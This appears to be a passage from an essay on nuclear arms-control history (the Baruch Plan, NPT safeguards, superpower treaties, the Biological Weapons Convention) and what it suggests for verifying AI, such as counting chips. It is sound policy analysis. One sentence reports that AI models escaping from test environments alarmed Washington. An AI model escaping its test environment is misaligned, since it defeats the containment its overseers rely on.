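The strongest explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. After Hiroshima he gave the Soviet project full support, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. There is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, but Stalin's actions fit this account. On this account, much depended on Stalin himself. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more willing to accommodate the United States.

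Another explanation is that the plan would have preserved the American advantage. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs for most of the process. Soviet officials also expected America and its allies to control any international authority. These concerns gave Stalin a good reason to reject Baruch's version, but he might well have rejected a fairer one. The Acheson-Lilienthal report also let the United States keep its bombs until the end, and any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bomber crews where the Soviet plants were.

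Many of the people involved did not expect or even want an agreement. By mid-1946 Truman's government was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and so was the Soviet government, which also hoped to learn about the American programme. Baruch believed his plan was the most the United States could offer and that it would be better off with no agreement than with a weaker one. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, however, seem to have believed in their own plan. The insincerity resulted partly from the other obstacles, since a government that thinks its opponent will never agree has little reason to make a risky concession.

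The timing was also poor. In February 1946 Americans learned of a Soviet atomic spy ring in Canada, and in March the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran. American support for sharing atomic technology fell before Baruch presented his plan. An earlier proposal would have avoided these crises, but it would not have changed Stalin's decision to build a bomb or settled who should disarm first.

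Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have prevented it. That seems right for the 1946 negotiations but less certain for 1944, before Hiroshima made the Soviet atomic project urgent. Even in 1944, though, the United States would have had to offer Stalin something he valued more than a bomb.

### Could force have stopped the Soviet bomb?

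Some Americans, including generals such as Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force to stop the Soviet project before it produced a bomb. This was an early version of the sabotage that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction now propose. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

The United States was in no position to attack the Soviet Union. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it did not know where many of the Soviet plants were. The Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of Europe. The American public was also tired of war. Officials who believed Groves's confident estimate saw no need to hurry, which weakened the case for both an attack and an agreement.

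### What can one failure teach?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a great shock can briefly make radical ideas respectable, but that support for such ideas is fragile and partly cynical. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, officially proposed giving them up to an international body with more power over its members than any that then existed. Some officials backed international control because voters liked it, because they wanted to keep atomic policy inside their own department, or because they expected to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. Others changed their minds, including Oppenheimer, who had drafted the plan but in 1947 asked the American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations.

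The public was just as divided. In a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. A month later 67% supported an agreement among the great powers and other countries never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control by the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The outcome alone is weak evidence of how likely such a plan was to succeed. Suppose one person gives a plan like Baruch's a 20% chance of success and another gives it a 1% chance. The first expects failure with 80% probability and the second with 99%, so the plan's failure hardly helps to decide between them. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore focus on how people made decisions along the way.

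This works better for some of their lessons than for others. They have many separate examples of secrecy leading to bad decisions, and it is easy to see how. The lesson about shock is weaker because the bomb appeared just as a world war was ending and governments were founding the United Nations. Americans might have been ready for radical proposals because of the bomb, the war or both. The evidence that support is fragile comes from many people, but most were reacting to the same Soviet actions, so they count for less than the same number of independent cases.

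If shock does open a brief opportunity, the timing of events in 1945 and 1946 suggests that a detailed plan should exist beforehand. Because the bomb was secret, hardly anyone had worked on international control before Hiroshima. Acheson and Lilienthal finished their report seven months later, after the spy scandal had turned many Americans against international control.

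## Did treaties and inspections work, and are they a model for other technologies?

After the 1946 talks failed, governments tried narrower agreements that left bombs and power stations under national control. These agreements depended on verification, which is how each party checks that the others comply.

Verification is difficult because an inspector looking for cheating may also see military secrets. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the Americans wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The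 treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

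The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957. Their system of checks, known as safeguards, resembles a bank audit. Each country declares its nuclear material, and at each plant the inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They try to notice if a country diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency takes to be 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is fairly easy at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in large units that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the margin of error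 is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

An audit also covers only what a country has declared. In the 1980s Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors saw only the buildings Iraq had declared, and outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them test dust and soil for traces of nuclear work, but countries can refuse it.

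Inspectors caught North Korea cheating but had no power to punish it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

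Governments may also ignore inspectors who find nothing. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own searches later showed the agency was right. Using force can make inspection harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

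### How much did the treaty achieve?

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gets too much credit for keeping the number low. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under heavy American pressure and with promises of protection. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have nuclear weapons and succeeded in getting them.

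The essay also says that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's programme, which is doubtful because Iraq greatly expanded its secret work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. But the other cases show that the treaty was rarely a country's only reason for restraint. Kennedy's forecast is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, since he was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger.

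Still, a state that gives up the bomb because its rival has done so needs a way to check that the rival has not cheated. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and also accepted IAEA inspections. Democracy may explain why they wanted to stop competing, but the inspections made it easier for each to trust that the other had stopped.

### Treaties between the superpowers

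The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated limits on their own weapons, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START).

| Agreement | What it required | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, and limits on missile defences | Satellites and other monitoring from a distance |
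| INF (1987) | Destruction of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors at bases, destruction sites and a missile factory in each country |
| START I (1991) | No more than 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Inspections, lists of weapons and shared data from test flights |
| New START (2010) | No more than 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data |

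Satellite images showed how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and both sides kept adding warheads to each missile. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have restricted missiles with several warheads, but the US Senate never approved it.

Inspectors on the ground could distinguish missiles that looked the same from the outside, such as the Soviet SS-20, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they used a neutron detector, which worked because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by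 1991, and the inspections ended in 2001 as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

An inspection system can work even if it misses small violations. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. They could make up to ten of these visits a year. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. If each visit checked one missile at random, the chance of catching at least one violation would be 65% in one year and 88% in two. If the country cheated on only 1% of its missiles, the chance would be about 10% a year, but cheating on that scale would hardly threaten an opponent with hundreds of warheads safe at sea.

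The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, nearly nine-tenths of them Russian or American. The treaties explain only part of this decline. The largest cuts came as the Cold War ended, and in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel promises, without inspections. None of the treaties in the table required anyone to destroy the warheads themselves. The treaties more clearly helped each side see what the other had deployed, so that neither had to plan for the worst it could imagine.

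That source of information is gone. New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center considers the old two-sided framework obsolete because China's arsenal is growing so fast. Equal numbers can satisfy two rivals, but each of three may want to match the other two combined, which is impossible for all three at once.

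### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly broke it. Its programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments had suspected a programme for years, especially after the Sverdlovsk leak, but learned how large it was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

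Inspections might not have prevented this, because biology is harder to inspect than nuclear material. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a country can destroy its stocks and grow new ones within weeks. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

Iraq's experience after 1991 suggests that inspections can still uncover a hidden weapons programme. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for four years from some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted. Visits to laboratories missed it, but inspectors exposed it by counting imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes, far more than its hospitals could need, and in 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons. Some researchers hope to expose hidden AI programmes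 in a similar way, by counting the chips that run AI.

### How different is AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ. The comparison gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and stability, warnings from policies that failed, and precedents such as the Baruch Plan that make ambitious proposals respectable. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

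Her method somewhat favours that conclusion, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. That would exclude most people who thought the comparison worthless. Concepts borrowed from nuclear strategy can also mislead. The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, suggests retaliation, although the proposal involves striking first. Her central point still holds, because a warning from history can be sound even if the two technologies are physically very different.

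Critics of the comparison stress four differences. The most basic is that software can spread by copying. A country that gives away plutonium has less of it, but a company that publishes an AI model keeps it while others download copies. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that tens of firms and countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. The article favours focusing on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to restrict the technology.

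Private companies lead AI development. Experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that states developed and controlled nuclear technology, while commercial uses drive AI research. Private ownership alone does not prevent inspection. The IAEA inspects privately owned power stations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows inspections of private factories. The pace of change in AI may be a bigger problem. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that treaties take so long to negotiate that AI may change a great deal in the meantime.

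A third difference is the range of uses. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear model raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, but fuel for an ordinary power station usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, compared with about 90% in a typical bomb. Inspectors can measure that difference, whereas an AI model that finds security flaws for a company to repair can also find them for a thief to exploit.

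AI has had no event like Hiroshima. The *Foreign Affairs* essay says that reports of AI models escaping from test environments alarmed Washington but are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure. But a shock may matter less than this suggests. Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement in 1946, and the NPT did not open for signature until 1968. Hatz cites the view of Boudreaux and his co-authors that the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from spreading.

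### Counting chips instead of bombs

The best reply to critics who think AI can't be inspected is that inspectors could check hardware instead of software. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification and concluded that the difficulties of verifying AI might be reduced to a level that past treaties managed. Governments would have to focus on things they can check, especially chips, and develop the methods and institutions beforehand.

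Chips resemble uranium and plutonium in two useful ways, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Daley describes how a treaty between the United States and China might use these similarities. Each country would have to declare any training run (the process of building a model from data) that used more than a certain amount of computing. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if the figures did not match. Cryptography might eventually make it possible to prove how much work a chip had done without revealing what the work was.

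Nuclear inspections are an imperfect model for AI. Girish Sastry and his colleagues, cited by Hatz, warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that once a developer releases a trained model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it behaves, hardware inspectors cannot recover them. Undeclared data centres would also pose the same problem as Iraq's undeclared buildings.

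A treaty limit on computing for AI would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve. If that computing requirement halved every year, a limit that was right when governments signed the treaty would be 32 times too high five years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each revision would give governments a chance to renegotiate the whole treaty.

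It is harder for inspectors to find out what an AI system can do than how much computing went into it. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the neutron detector, which gave a physical reading that experts on both sides could accept. No equivalent exists for AI. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence. Lin (2025) thinks international limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems are unlikely because they would be very hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. He recommends that each country reduce the risks from its own use of AI, which does not require it to trust other countries.

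Better inspection technology may not solve the problem, because it can also reveal more secrets. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. With AI, a rival might learn how to train a better model from records detailed enough to prove compliance, and more powerful software for analysing the records would make this easier. Governments would then want to hide more, which would leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty could use that doubt to demand further checks. The test-ban negotiators had the same dispute over whether to allow three visits or seven, but better seismographs did not make earthquakes harder to distinguish from bombs.

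### Helping a rival to be safe

Rivals can sometimes reduce a danger without limiting their weapons. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American efforts, some of them unsuccessful, to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. A country may want its enemy to have these locks because an unauthorised launch by the enemy could kill the country's own citizens.

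Ding found that cooperation depends on trust and on how complicated the technology is. A government can explain a simple idea without revealing much, but helping another country install a complicated device requires specialists from both to work closely together, which may expose things each side wants to hide. By the same logic, American and Chinese laboratories could probably exchange descriptions of dangerous behaviour in their models, or tests for finding it. Sharing a safety method that requires detailed knowledge of how a model was trained would be much harder.

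### The dispute in 2026

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues against treating nuclear history as a success that others can copy. It points to the NPT's mixed record and cites the Cuban missile crisis and other near misses as evidence that treaties and hotlines do not fully explain the 81 years without nuclear war. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, lists the kinds of proposal the essay is responding to. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested an agreement like the NPT under which only states with adequate regulation at home could own powerful chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours an inspection body similar to the IAEA.

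In the War on the Rocks article *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear comparison useful mainly for showing which safeguards AI lacks. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, but voters chose him and Congress can remove him. By contrast, the head of an AI company can release a dangerous model and answers mainly to investors. Armies guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by getting their products to as many people as possible. Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts say, they need comparable protection, though she doubts this is possible. In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

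Supporters of treaties can accept most of this. Fujimoto and Benz agree that current arms control methods are not ready for AI, and conclude that AI researchers should help develop new ones. They also discuss confidence-building measures, where countries share information about military AI without accepting limits on it. Kreps and colleagues find traditional arms control unsuitable for artificial general intelligence and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

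Much of the dispute comes from treating "the nuclear model" as one thing, when some of its lessons depend on the physical properties of uranium and missiles and others only on how governments behave.

| Lesson from the treaties | Does it need physical similarity? | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing materials can reveal a diversion | Yes | Possible for chips, but not for copied models |
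| A measurement can separate banned items from permitted ones | Yes | No accepted measurement exists for dangerous software |
| Cheats use sites they have not declared | No | Inspectors must look for unregistered chips, not only audit registered ones |
| A limit moves competition to whatever it leaves out | No | A limit on training would encourage other ways of improving models |
| Detection achieves little without a response | No | Governments should agree beforehand what follows a violation |

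The critics are therefore right that an "IAEA for AI" could not do for models what the IAEA does for plutonium. They are less convincing if they mean that we can learn little from nuclear history. After SALT I, governments still wanted an advantage, so they competed on warheads, which the treaty did not limit. AI developers have the same incentive.

Treaties also need a common interest, regardless of the physics. Daley's proposed treaty would mainly give each country warning of what the other was doing, which both might want if neither expected a small lead to last. But a leading country that thought its advantage could become permanent would have little reason to give that warning, however good the inspections were.
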